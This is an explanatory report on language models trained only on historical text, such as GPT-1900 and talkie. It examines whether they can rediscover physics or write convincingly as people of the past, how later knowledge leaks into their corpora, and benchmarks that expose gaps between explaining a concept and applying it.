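Light can knock electrons out of a metal. Heinrich Hertz came across the effect in 1887, when ultraviolet light made a metal plate give off sparks. The puzzle, as the American Physical Society's *Einstein and The Photoelectric Effect* explains, was that each metal needed light of a minimum frequency, while brighter light produced more electrons. The electrons' energy doesn't depend on the brightness, and they come out almost at once, even in very dim light.

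In classical physics, light is a continuous wave that carries more energy when it is brighter, and an electron absorbs that energy gradually. Light of any colour should therefore free electrons from a metal if it is bright enough or shines for long enough. Suppose light delivers a millionth of a watt to each square metre of sodium. An atom with a cross-section of about 10⁻²⁰ square metres would collect about 10⁻²⁶ joules per second. Freeing an electron from sodium takes about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so by this account the first electron would appear after more than a year.

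Hla's question supplied observations of the effect and listed the classical assumptions that they challenge. GPT-1900 answered that light comes in disconnected parts. That sounds like Einstein's explanation of 1905, in which light delivers its energy in separate portions, now called photons. But Einstein also stated how much energy each portion carries:

K = hf − W

Here K is the greatest energy an electron can leave with, f is the light's frequency, h is Planck's constant and W is the energy needed to free an electron from the metal. For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. A portion of red light carries about 1.8 electronvolts, so no electron escapes however many portions arrive. A portion of violet light carries about 3.1 electronvolts, so an electron can leave with up to 0.8. If the violet light's frequency doubles, each portion carries 6.2 electronvolts and an electron can leave with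 up to 3.9, almost five times as much.

The link between light's energy and its frequency explains most of the photoelectric effect. If light came in parts whose size depended on its brightness, a bright red lamp would free electrons from sodium, but it doesn't. So the statement that light is disconnected is only the start of an explanation. According to Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, GPT-1900 did not develop its flash of inspiration any further, and it failed in most cases.

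### Gravity, light and the ether

Hla also gave the model Einstein's lift thought experiment. One of its answers connected gravity and light through the ether, the medium that 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves.

A physicist of the 1890s could reasonably have said this, and it is right in one respect, since it has gravity and light affecting each other. But the lift argument works without a medium, because everything in the lift moves in the same way relative to the floor, whatever it is made of. An ether that transmits gravity to light would be an additional mechanism, and someone would have to explain why it bends light exactly as much as acceleration does.

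The idea that matter attracts light was also already old. In *Opticks* (1704), Isaac Newton asked whether bodies act on light at a distance and bend its rays. He thought of light as a stream of small particles, as did many writers until the wave theory displaced this view in the early 19th century. Text from before 1900 contains many descriptions of light as separate pieces, so the photoelectric answer could as easily be a return to Newton's particles as a step towards Einstein's.

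### Four ways to reach the same sentence

Hla concluded that the model was most likely parroting plausible words. We can judge how much the experiment supports this by comparing it with three other explanations. The model may have had some insight, the question may have given the answer away, or later physics may have leaked into the training text.

The question helped the model by listing assumptions and indicating that something on the list was wrong, which was help that a scientist in 1899 didn't have. If the list includes the claim that light is continuous, a model can produce the striking answer just by denying that claim. The reinforcement learning made this easier because it used only problems that classical physics couldn't explain, and a model trained on them can learn to reject the classical view before considering the evidence.

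Leakage is also possible. The card for a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, notes that the standard base model includes some data from after 1900. Another card, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, describes the physics text behind the reinforcement learning models as coming from before 1905, not 1900. The difference matters because in December 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed amounts. *GPT-1905*, the card for a sister model trained on text up to 1905, says that the model has learned Planck's early work but not the concept of the photon. A model trained on Planck's work would still have to apply his idea to light itself, but that is a much shorter step than starting without it.

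Reinforcement learning could have produced the answer even from clean data. The card for version 6 names the method as REINFORCE, which in its usual form changes the parameters in proportion to

(score − average score) × gradient of log P(answer)

Suppose the model answers in terms of ether waves 98% of the time and scores 0.2, and answers that light comes in separate packets 2% of the time and scores 0.6. The average score is 0.208. Training adjusts each answer by the difference between its score and the average, which is +0.392 for the rare answer and −0.008 for the common one. After enough rounds, the rare answer becomes the usual one. Training would reinforce it equally whether it came from reasoning about electrons or from a lucky choice of words. A judge with knowledge of modern physics is likely to favour phrases that resemble it, and so give hints unintentionally.

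Hla found that the model favoured classical terms before post-training, which fits the suspicion that the modern-sounding language came from the example answers or the judge. This doesn't show that the base model couldn't reason about the evidence, because its task was to predict old text. A physicist asked in 1895 to guess what colleagues would write next would also have chosen classical terms.

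The way Hla selected the models is another reason for caution. Version 6 is the checkpoint with the highest evaluation score (0.58) in its run, and a later version did better. *GPT-1900 Drafts* lists 15 more models whose names indicate reinforcement learning. With so many versions, and several possible answers from each, a few answers are bound to sound impressive.

Parroting therefore seems the best explanation, though the experiment can't rule out some insight. As a control to help separate the two, we could give the model false observations in which any colour of light frees electrons after a delay and brighter light makes them faster. The wave theory predicts these results, so a model that reasons from the evidence should keep the theory. If it still answered that light comes in disconnected parts, it would be repeating a phrase it had learned in training. Hla could also ask the stricter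 model the original question many times and count how often it gives the same answer.

### talkie, a larger model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a much larger period model, released in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. The team also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and the same amount of computation. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, though the gap shrank by about half when the team removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

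In one test, period models had to write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. Each prompt included a few finished programs as examples, and a model had 100 attempts at each problem. The period models did far worse than modern ones, although they improved slowly with size. Each of their correct programs was either a single simple line or a small change to an example.

In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a word by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus to a minus:

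- Encoding: new position = (old position + 5) mod 26
- Decoding: new position = (old position − 5) mod 26

If "a" is 0, "x" is 23. Adding 5 gives 28, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 26, so the code letter is "c". Decoding subtracts 5 from 2, which gives −3, and this has to become 23 again. Taking the remainder after dividing by 26 does this in Python, which never returns a negative remainder when the divisor is positive. In C, the same expression gives −3 and the wrong character. The model had no obvious way to know which convention applied.

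Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The model at least did more than copy, because it changed the one symbol that mattered. But people had written about ciphers for centuries before 1930, so only the notation was new. Repeated attempts also make a lucky success more likely. A model with a 1% chance of finding the right edit on each attempt has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Better evidence would come from testing functions that need different inverses, such as multiplying or reversing the order of the letters, and recording how often the first attempt works.

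### Surprise at the future

The team also measured how well talkie predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. They expressed its surprise in bits per byte, which is the loss on the description divided by its length:

surprise = −ln P(description) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested three period models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia, while the surprise of a modern model, Llama 3.1, stayed roughly flat.

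The rise shows that the corpus lacks most information about the later world, but it reveals little about whether the model can reason forward from 1930. A description of a space launch contains unfamiliar words and names, so it would be hard to predict even for a model with an excellent grasp of the politics and science of its day. A few later documents could also leak into the corpus without much changing the average for a whole decade.

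### How the future gets in

An early version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, although he took office more than two years after the training cutoff. Its answer wrongly said he left office in 1937 and misdated two 1933 laws to 1935. Leaked knowledge can look like this, with a few correct facts mixed with guesses. Information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War still leaked into the larger talkie. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus for anachronisms, but a filter can miss documents with wrong dates or with later introductions and footnotes.

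In controlled tests, models trained on old books scanned with conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70%. Newer software that uses a language model transcribes the pages more accurately but sometimes adds modern facts to the text.

TypewriterLM, a period model built by Luo and colleagues, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, but it had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to series of publications that library records had dated by their first year. A journal founded before the cutoff could therefore bring in decades of later issues, which is especially relevant to physics. The *Philosophical Magazine*, for example, began in 1798 and published Niels Bohr's quantum model of the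 atom in 1913.

To measure leakage, they asked several models about events before and after each model's cutoff. The relaxed score required some knowledge of the event beyond its year, and the strict score also required the correct year.

| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900, chat version | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
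| TypewriterLM, larger set of example answers | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The low scores on later events do not rule out a small leak of later text into the corpus. GPT-1900 was tested on 1,246 of these events. If its corpus had covered 1% of them, and it had recalled those at the same rate as earlier events, we would expect 1,246 × 0.01 × 0.056, or 0.7 strict answers. A score of zero is therefore consistent with a leak of that size. If the corpus had covered 10%, we would expect about seven, so a leak that large is unlikely. But a handful of pages on Planck could affect the answers to the physics questions without affecting the score on a test about wars and treaties.

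Post-training also introduces modern influences. The team behind talkie, a model of 1930, took their first example answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers and hold conversations with it. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles, the numbered lists popular on websites. Levine and colleagues hope to use period models as judges instead. The judge in Hla's experiment could similarly have taught GPT-1900 to sound like a quantum physicist.

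Luo and colleagues excluded modern language more strictly. In their example answers, every word had to come from a single historical document, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". The resulting chat models followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900. The rule restricts vocabulary but doesn't remove all modern influence, because a modern model helped choose which answers to keep.

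### What a decisive test would need

The test first needs a stronger model, because a weak model's failure shows little. Levine and colleagues planned a larger model for the summer of 2026 and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. But talkie was still the largest period model in Luo and colleagues' comparison, and in October 2026 Wilkowski wrote that there was not enough ready-to-use historical text for really large models.

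A larger model would still need the relevant texts in its training data. Both talkie and TypewriterLM learned mainly from English text, while Einstein and Planck published in German. General relativity also uses a form of calculus that Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita set out in French in 1900. A model that had to invent this calculus as well as the theory would face a harder problem than Einstein did.

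Each journal issue in the corpus would need its own date, not just the date of the series. Post-training could use problems from old textbooks whose answers a program can check, so that no modern judge would be involved until the test was over. The developers would also have to set the questions and the number of attempts in advance and report every answer.

The questions should describe what physicists had observed without listing the assumptions to reject. They should also include puzzles in which the old theory was right, because a model that has learned only to declare old physics wrong would get these wrong. In 1914 James Chadwick found that electrons from one kind of radioactive decay come out with a continuous range of energies, as if some of the energy had vanished. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy, but Wolfgang Pauli kept it and in 1930 proposed that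 an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carried away the missing energy.

Finally, the model should have to calculate something. It could derive how much the Sun bends starlight, where 0.87 arcseconds would match Einstein's 1911 result and 1.75 would require general relativity. The same equations should also explain why Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts. Astronomers knew that figure before 1900, so the model could have copied it, but deriving both results from one set of assumptions would be hard to explain as repetition of the training text. It would also come close to meeting the strong standard for a model of the subject. Accurate prediction alone does not meet that standard, because the orbit study showed that a network can predict planets' orbits well without learning Newton's law.

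Some researchers avoid the problem of old text by inventing the physics. ARIA (2026), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes a simple system called Albert that uses instruments to explore virtual worlds with laws completely different from ours. No corpus can contain those laws, so researchers can test the strongest current models without removing a century of physics from their training. However, these models have learned modern scientific methods, so the test can show that a model can discover an unfamiliar law, but not that it could have found relativity with only the ideas available in 1911.

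## Asking models to write as people of the past

The physics questions required period models to go beyond anything written at the time. Writing as people did then is a more modest task, and researchers can check the results against real texts. Hayk Grigorian, a computer science student in Pennsylvania, tried this as a hobby in 2025 with TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model trained on books, newspapers and legal documents published in London between 1800 and 1875.

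### A protest in 1834

Grigorian gave the model the opening "It was the year of our Lord 1834". The model continued that "the streets of London were filled with protest and petition" and later mentioned Lord Palmerston. Grigorian looked up the year and was surprised to find that there had been protests, as Edwards (2025) reports in *College student’s “time travel” AI experiment accidentally outputs real 1834 history*.

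The first sentence fits a real event well. According to the University of Warwick's *Meeting of trades unionists in Copenhagen Fields, Islington, 21 April 1834*, a huge crowd met that day to support six farm workers from Tolpuddle who had been sentenced to transportation after forming a union. The marchers carried a petition with over 200,000 signatures through London.

The link to Palmerston is looser than Grigorian thought. The project's notes, *TimeCapsule LLM*, describe Palmerston as tied to the event, but he was foreign secretary, and it was the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, who refused the petition. The rest of the passage makes little sense, with phrases such as "the day of law has reached us" and "the prosperity and prosperity".

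A model can write a true sentence and then nonsense because the true part needs only short-range associations. If texts that mention London in 1834 often mention unrest, a network that has learned this will give "protest" a higher probability once that date has appeared in the text. The two-word table similarly paired Waterloo with 1815. An argument about why people were protesting would have required the model to keep track of a cause over several sentences, which it couldn't do.

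Even the association with 1834 is uncertain. The Chartists, who campaigned for working men's right to vote, brought mass petitions to Parliament in 1839, 1842 and 1848, and Palmerston held high office for much of the period the corpus covers. A model that had learned only that London had petitions and Palmerston was important could have written the same sentence. Grigorian could test this by giving the model the same opening many times for each year from 1800 to 1875 and counting how often petitions and each minister appear.

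### A benchmark made from old books

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a much larger test, with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Depending on the question, the model must supply a missing sentence or phrase, write a new passage or line of dialogue, state a fact, draw an inference, or admit that nobody could have known the answer at the time. For example, a model answering as a 1924 radio textbook should decline to explain the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna, which did not exist until the 1940s.

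Almost all the correct answers come word for word from the old texts, because nobody alive can reliably write as a person of 1870. Each question also comes with a description of the writer, since people in 1870 disagreed as much as people do now.

One question is how central Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. Macaulay was a British official who wrote a famous minute in favour of teaching in English. The model has to answer as the Indian physician and nationalist Baman Das Basu did in a 1922 history. Basu wrote that Indians had taken the lead, and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay's minute. One of the wrong answers, called distractors, comes from a British government commission of 1882, which judged Macaulay's influence decisive in the choice of English.

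Both passages are real, and the college could have come first even if the minute later changed government policy. The commission's answer is wrong here only because Basu would not have given it. So a model needs to know the facts about Indian schools and work out which of them a nationalist historian would choose, and for what argument.

A commercial model might do well because it had memorised the books. Underwood and colleagues avoided famous authors and tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on 60 passages from 16 of the books. They removed a name from each passage that nobody could work out from the context and asked the models to supply it. The models got none right in 240 attempts. In a multiple-choice version, models that were better at picking the names from a book were no better at the benchmark questions on that book. Word-for-word memory is therefore an unlikely explanation, but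 a model could still have picked up an author's opinions without remembering the names.

### Scoring probabilities and scoring prose

Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. For open models, they measured the probability that a model gave to each token of the real answer and of the distractors. They counted the answer with the highest probability per token as the model's choice, so that long answers wouldn't lose just for being long.

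Companies don't usually release these probabilities for commercial models, so the second method has a model write its own answer. For 520 of the simpler questions, Anthropic's Claude compares this answer with the real one, without being told which is which, and passes it if it is at least as good. The other 346 questions, which include all those that ask for new passages or dialogue, get partial credit. Claude compares the model's answer with every real answer and distractor, in both orders, and the results give each text a strength θ. The chance that text a beats text b is then

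P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₐ − θ_b))

In one example, a US Army engineer in 1861 discusses whether large smooth-bore guns are still useful now that rifled guns are more accurate. Two real passages have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, a British artillery text from 1864 has −3.12, and GPT-4o's answer has −1.65. By the formula, GPT-4o's answer would beat the 1864 text 81% of the time but the weaker real passage only 4.5% of the time. A final step converts strengths to scores so that an average real answer gets 0.90, and GPT-4o's answer got 0.16.

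GPT-4o wrote that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Underwood and colleagues think this probably lowered its score, because an engineer in 1861 couldn't be so sure that rifled guns would prevail. The claim is true, but the model was supposed to write as someone who didn't know how things would turn out.

### Period models and commercial models

The first table shows how often an open model gave the real answer the highest probability. The model talkie, trained only on text from before 1931, did best in every category.

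| Model | Missing passages | New passages | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| The same Qwen model, fine-tuned on old books | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

Because the modern twin has the same design, talkie's lead over it must come mostly from the training text, but much of that lead may be a matter of style. Underwood and colleagues point out that a modern model can choose a wrong answer for its modern wording. The fine-tuned Qwen model's results support this. It was fine-tuned on only 14.6 million tokens from 119 old books, a tiny fraction of talkie's training text, but scored almost as well as talkie on missing passages. Its score for knowledge and inference fell slightly.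 A network can learn how people wrote from a few million tokens much more easily than it can learn what they knew.

When the models had to write their own answers, the commercial ones scored far higher. The scores in the second table run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Missing passages | New passages | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
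| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong descriptions | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

GPT, Gemini and Kimi appear only in the second table. The poor result for talkie there is weak evidence of what it learned from old text, because it is a smaller model with weaker post-training and had trouble following even the instructions for missing passages. Anthropic's models are absent because Claude was the judge.

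For new passages, the best scores are well below the 90 that an average real answer gets. Six people who compared pairs of answers agreed with the automatic ranking 69% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (67%), although many of the pairs were close calls. The team estimates that for every 10 points between two models' scores, readers are 5 percentage points more likely to prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. They would therefore choose GPT-5.6's answer over GPT-4o's about 73% of the time.

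For this report, the most useful comparison is the one in which Underwood and colleagues kept each question but swapped the description of the writer for one from another question. GPT-5.4's score for new passages dropped by almost 14 points, to 54.3, so its answers depend on who is supposed to be writing. But that was still ten points higher than GPT-4.1 scored with the right descriptions. Models apparently earn much of their credit for a competent answer in roughly the right style, regardless of who is supposed to be writing.

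The remaining faults are mostly exaggeration. When models imitate 19th-century novels, their characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels would not, and the women are excessively pious. A classifier trained to date prose typically places GPT-6 Astra's answers within about four years of the target, but another classifier, trained to detect machine imitations, can still easily tell them from real period prose.

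Wording can also be part of an argument. An 1888 medical textbook states that "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", while a modern model wrote of the "primary driver" of blood flow. "Primary driver" was rare before 1960 and, unlike "real cause", it allows for other causes. A model that gets the phrase wrong may therefore misrepresent how the writer thought about causes.

### Recognising a weak answer

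Underwood and colleagues then took answers that had scored below 0.5 and showed each one, alongside the real answer, to the model that had written it. The model had to choose the one that fitted better. All the reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, chose the real answer 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This suggests that the models have information about the past that they don't fully use when they write. A model may be able to tell that an engineer in 1861 would not have been so confident about rifled guns, yet still write him that way. In terms of the two conditions for representation, the model has the information, but the information has too little influence on the output. If so, a passage full of anachronisms is poor evidence that a model doesn't know the period.

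Alternatively, recognition may just be easier than writing, as it usually is for people taking multiple-choice tests. A writer has to satisfy every constraint, while a judge needs to notice only one violation. If a passage has ten constraints and a writer has a 95% chance of satisfying each one, the whole passage will be right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), even though the writer knows the rules well. The judge can also compare the passage with the real answer, which contains names and details the writer never had.

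The models may also be recognising machine-written prose instead of historical mistakes. The team's classifier, a much smaller network built only to detect imitations, got 88% of its test passages right. Claude had also already judged the selected answers weaker than real ones, so some of the result may only reflect that language models agree about what looks weak.

One example does seem to require knowledge of the period. The team gave Claude Opus 5 four passages about sleeves and asked it to find the two that did not come from American ladies' magazines of the 1870s. Claude said one was machine-written, because a real fashion writer would have named the fabric and the type of sleeve. It dated the other to Britain between about 1825 and 1835, citing words such as "pelisse", a kind of coat. Both answers were right, and a person wrote the second passage, so Claude can't have rejected it for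 sounding like a machine. But the trial was informal and, as with its explanation of addition, Claude may not have reached its answers in the way it described.

A fairer test would pair a model's weak answer with real prose by the wrong person or from the wrong decade, which the benchmark already contains. Researchers could also let a model criticise and rewrite its drafts without seeing the real answer. If its score rose, the model must already have had the relevant constraint available. Underwood and colleagues expect something like this to work, and suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from more reflection by modern models rather than from training that excludes information about later periods. For instance, information that ferrite rod antennas came later helps a model leave them out of an answer set in 1924. However, the reasoning models could already reflect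 before answering, and none scored above 72.

### Tests of expert knowledge

To write convincingly as someone from the past, a model also needs to know a good deal of history. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, published in 2024, was an early test of expert knowledge. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues made its multiple-choice questions from 36,000 entries on some 600 societies in Seshat, a database in which historians and archaeologists record the features of past societies. The model had to decide whether a society had a given feature, such as writing, and whether historians had direct evidence or had inferred the answer.

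GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. It got 95.8% on a test of high-school world history. The difference is partly due to the unusual format, because a model can be right that a kingdom had courts and still get the question wrong by confusing direct with indirect evidence. These results are old, and the top models on Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a public record of scores on the test, are still from 2024.

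Newer models do very well on school exams. Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight models the Polish school-leaving history exams from three recent years. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while the average for Polish students was 44.1%. The papers and official answers are online, so the models could have memorised some of the answers.

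The models' mistakes are more informative than their average scores. One question was which of three documents was written first. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, scored no points on it in three attempts. Models tended to recognise the sources but put them in the wrong order. On a similar question, most of them judged the order by what the documents described instead of by who wrote them and when. A historian would know that a chronicle written in 1480 is later than a letter written in 1450, even if the chronicle describes a battle in 1410.

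Some essay topics called for an argument against the statement in the question, but GPT-5.4 failed to argue against it in two thirds of its attempts. Across the models, essays on the wrong side averaged 14.68 out of 15, almost the same as the 14.69 for essays on the right side. Examiners using this marking scheme reward a well-organised essay with accurate facts, which a model can produce without having decided what the facts support.

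Professional questions are much harder. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on China's imperial examinations, which selected officials for over 1,300 years. Historians wrote 400 questions and 10,891 marking criteria. On questions that required explaining terms, setting out facts and reasoning from evidence, the best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 28 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 14.

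In one group of tasks, the models had to write an essay as an examination candidate would have, following the literary form and avoiding forbidden characters. Qwen3-Max scored 87 on these but only 18 on the historians' questions, so it was far better at imitating a candidate than at explaining how the examination worked.

The two scores use different criteria, though, and the gap is probably smaller than it looks. A question about facts has about 26 criteria, so a correct but brief answer loses most of the marks. When Gao and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer to a professional standard, its score doubled from 13 to 26. They also compared the best models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students. The models were competitive on reasoning and candidates' essays, but did much worse than historians who could consult books at explaining terms and giving precise facts.

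The models were weakest at bringing together conflicting views and records. Most met no more than 12% of the criteria for this skill, and the best met 23%. Members of the Seshat team had similar difficulties when they tried using language models to gather data on revolts and coups. Zsambok (2026) discusses these problems in an essay titled *Persuasively Wrong*.

### What a model of a past society would contain

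Some psychologists hope to use period models as stand-ins for people they can no longer question. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* describes a proposal to compare how Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese would cooperate in economic games, with a language model playing each group. The proposal includes a warning that most surviving texts are by elites. The petition of 1834 had over 200,000 signatures, but most signers left no book or newspaper article for a model to learn from.

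A model of London in 1834 would have to represent people who seldom wrote, such as servants and dock workers, and what they earned, owed and feared. It would also need facts that writers left out because every reader knew them. Even perfect imitation of writers would therefore not be enough. Some of the missing information can be worked out from court records and account books, but a network trained to predict text is rewarded for doing so only where that helps it predict the next word.

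Conversations with a period model can't fill this gap. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict that model's moral judgments. Those who talked to talkie became less inclined to believe that people in the past were more moral. Yakura and colleagues present this as a finding about people today, and note that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people believed in 1930.

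Underwood and colleagues suggest using a model's probabilities for the more limited purpose of studying writers. A researcher could take a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure how probable it is under the model in other decades, countries and kinds of book. This might show, for example, that advice that was improper in a manual was already normal in novels. They think no model they tested is accurate enough for this yet.

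Under the weak standard, a language model that models a past society would have internal states that match the relations between people's positions and their opinions, and its writing would depend on those states. GPT-5.4's drop with the wrong descriptions is consistent with such a model, but also with a collection of stereotypes about nationalists, clergymen and engineers. The model and the stereotypes would give different results for people who don't fit the stereotypes. Basu was a nationalist but also a physician, and a good model of his society should predict where his views on medicine differed from those of other nationalists.

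The strong standard would require the model to work out what changes when circumstances do, for example how many people would have marched in 1834 if the court had let the six men go. Historians can't check that answer, but they could check predictions of what undigitised documents contain, such as the wages and rents in a parish's account books after a bad harvest. A model that predicted these better than the printed sources alone would allow must have learned something about how that society worked as well as how its authors wrote.

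## Correct explanations, failed applications and meaningless reasoning steps

Models writing as people of the past often recognised a better answer than the one they gave, and Claude's explanation of addition didn't match the method it used. Both cases conflict with what we usually assume about people, which is that someone who correctly explains how to do something can do it, and does it the way they describe. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test both assumptions on language models.

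### A rhyme scheme that GPT-4o could explain but not use

OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it was asked to write in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme. When it was then shown its own lines, it seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, which were elaborate facades with nothing behind them. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model defined every concept and then had to use it in three ways:

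- **Classification:** decide whether an example fits the concept.
- **Generation:** write an example that also meets some extra conditions.
- **Editing:** change an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it.

The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For the concepts they defined correctly, they still got about 28% of the classification questions wrong, along with 40% each of the generation and editing tasks.

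Mancoridis and colleagues report a 55% failure rate for classification, which is double the share of answers that were wrong. They doubled it to allow for guessing. A model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would get about a quarter wrong, so doubling the error rate estimates the share of answers it didn't know.

### Would people fail in the same way?

These results are surprising only if people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that they can, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. A haiku's lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5, 8 and 5 will give the wrong definition and write poems with the wrong syllable count, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake.

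To make this precise, they describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible definition or example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*

A model has Potemkin understanding if it agrees with f\* on the whole keystone but disagrees with it somewhere else. If models can have Potemkin understanding, a good exam result doesn't establish that they understand the subject, even if the exam is a good test of people's understanding.

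The weak point is the assumption that a definition is a keystone. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also criticises the lack of a human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues offer only selected examples of mistakes they think people wouldn't make. They did simulate a stricter keystone, which also required a model to classify several examples correctly, but this only modestly improved its results on further questions.

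*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) includes data on how people explained their answers to grid puzzles. When people produced the correct grid, 74% of the rules they gave were the intended ones and 4% were wrong. Most of the rest were missing or unclear. So when people solve a puzzle, the rule they state mostly matches what they did. But the data include no rules from people who got the grid wrong, so we can't tell how often people know a rule and fail to apply it.

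Some of the Potemkin tasks would also be hard for people who understand the concept. In one, the model had to invent a two-player game in which player 1 chooses the first action with a given probability in equilibrium. Suppose that probability is 0.3. Player 1's choices must then leave player 2 with no reason to prefer either action. If player 2's first action pays a or c, depending on what player 1 does, and the second pays b or d, this requires

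0.3a + 0.7c = 0.3b + 0.7d

The payoffs a = 9, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 4 work because both sides come to 3.4. Player 1's payoffs must be chosen with similar care, and some prompts also required every payoff to be different. A student could define the equilibrium perfectly and still choose payoffs that don't work. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all their generation tasks in game theory, while Claude 3.5 failed none of its generation tasks on psychological biases.

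The correct answers on psychological biases were partly a matter of judgment. For classification, the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists about a Reddit post, so a model that disagreed with them hadn't necessarily misunderstood the bias.

The failure rates are therefore a poor measure of how differently models and people understand concepts. The rhyming example is stronger evidence of a difference, since few people who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme would think that two words with unrelated sounds rhyme. Language models may make this mistake because they never hear words. They can learn the definition of a rhyme from any textbook, but they have to work out which words rhyme from spelling, poems and other written evidence.

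### Models that contradict themselves

Another test by Mancoridis and colleagues doesn't depend on assumptions about people. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether what it had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in about 6%. The reasoning models contradicted themselves less often, DeepSeek-R1 in 2% of cases and o3-mini in 1–2%. Frequent self-contradiction was therefore already avoidable in early 2025.

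A model can also be consistently wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was no better than DeepSeek-V3 at generating examples and was worse at editing them, with a failure rate of 52% compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3.

A contradiction also doesn't show which answer was wrong. In a related test, Claude wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. This is correct, because the two people share great-great-grandparents, but Claude then marked it as wrong.

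### Rules that no textbook defines

Textbooks define haikus and zero-sum games, so a model can define them by repeating what people have written. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested models on rules they have to work out for themselves. It used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, each row has one grey cell, whose position determines the row's colour.

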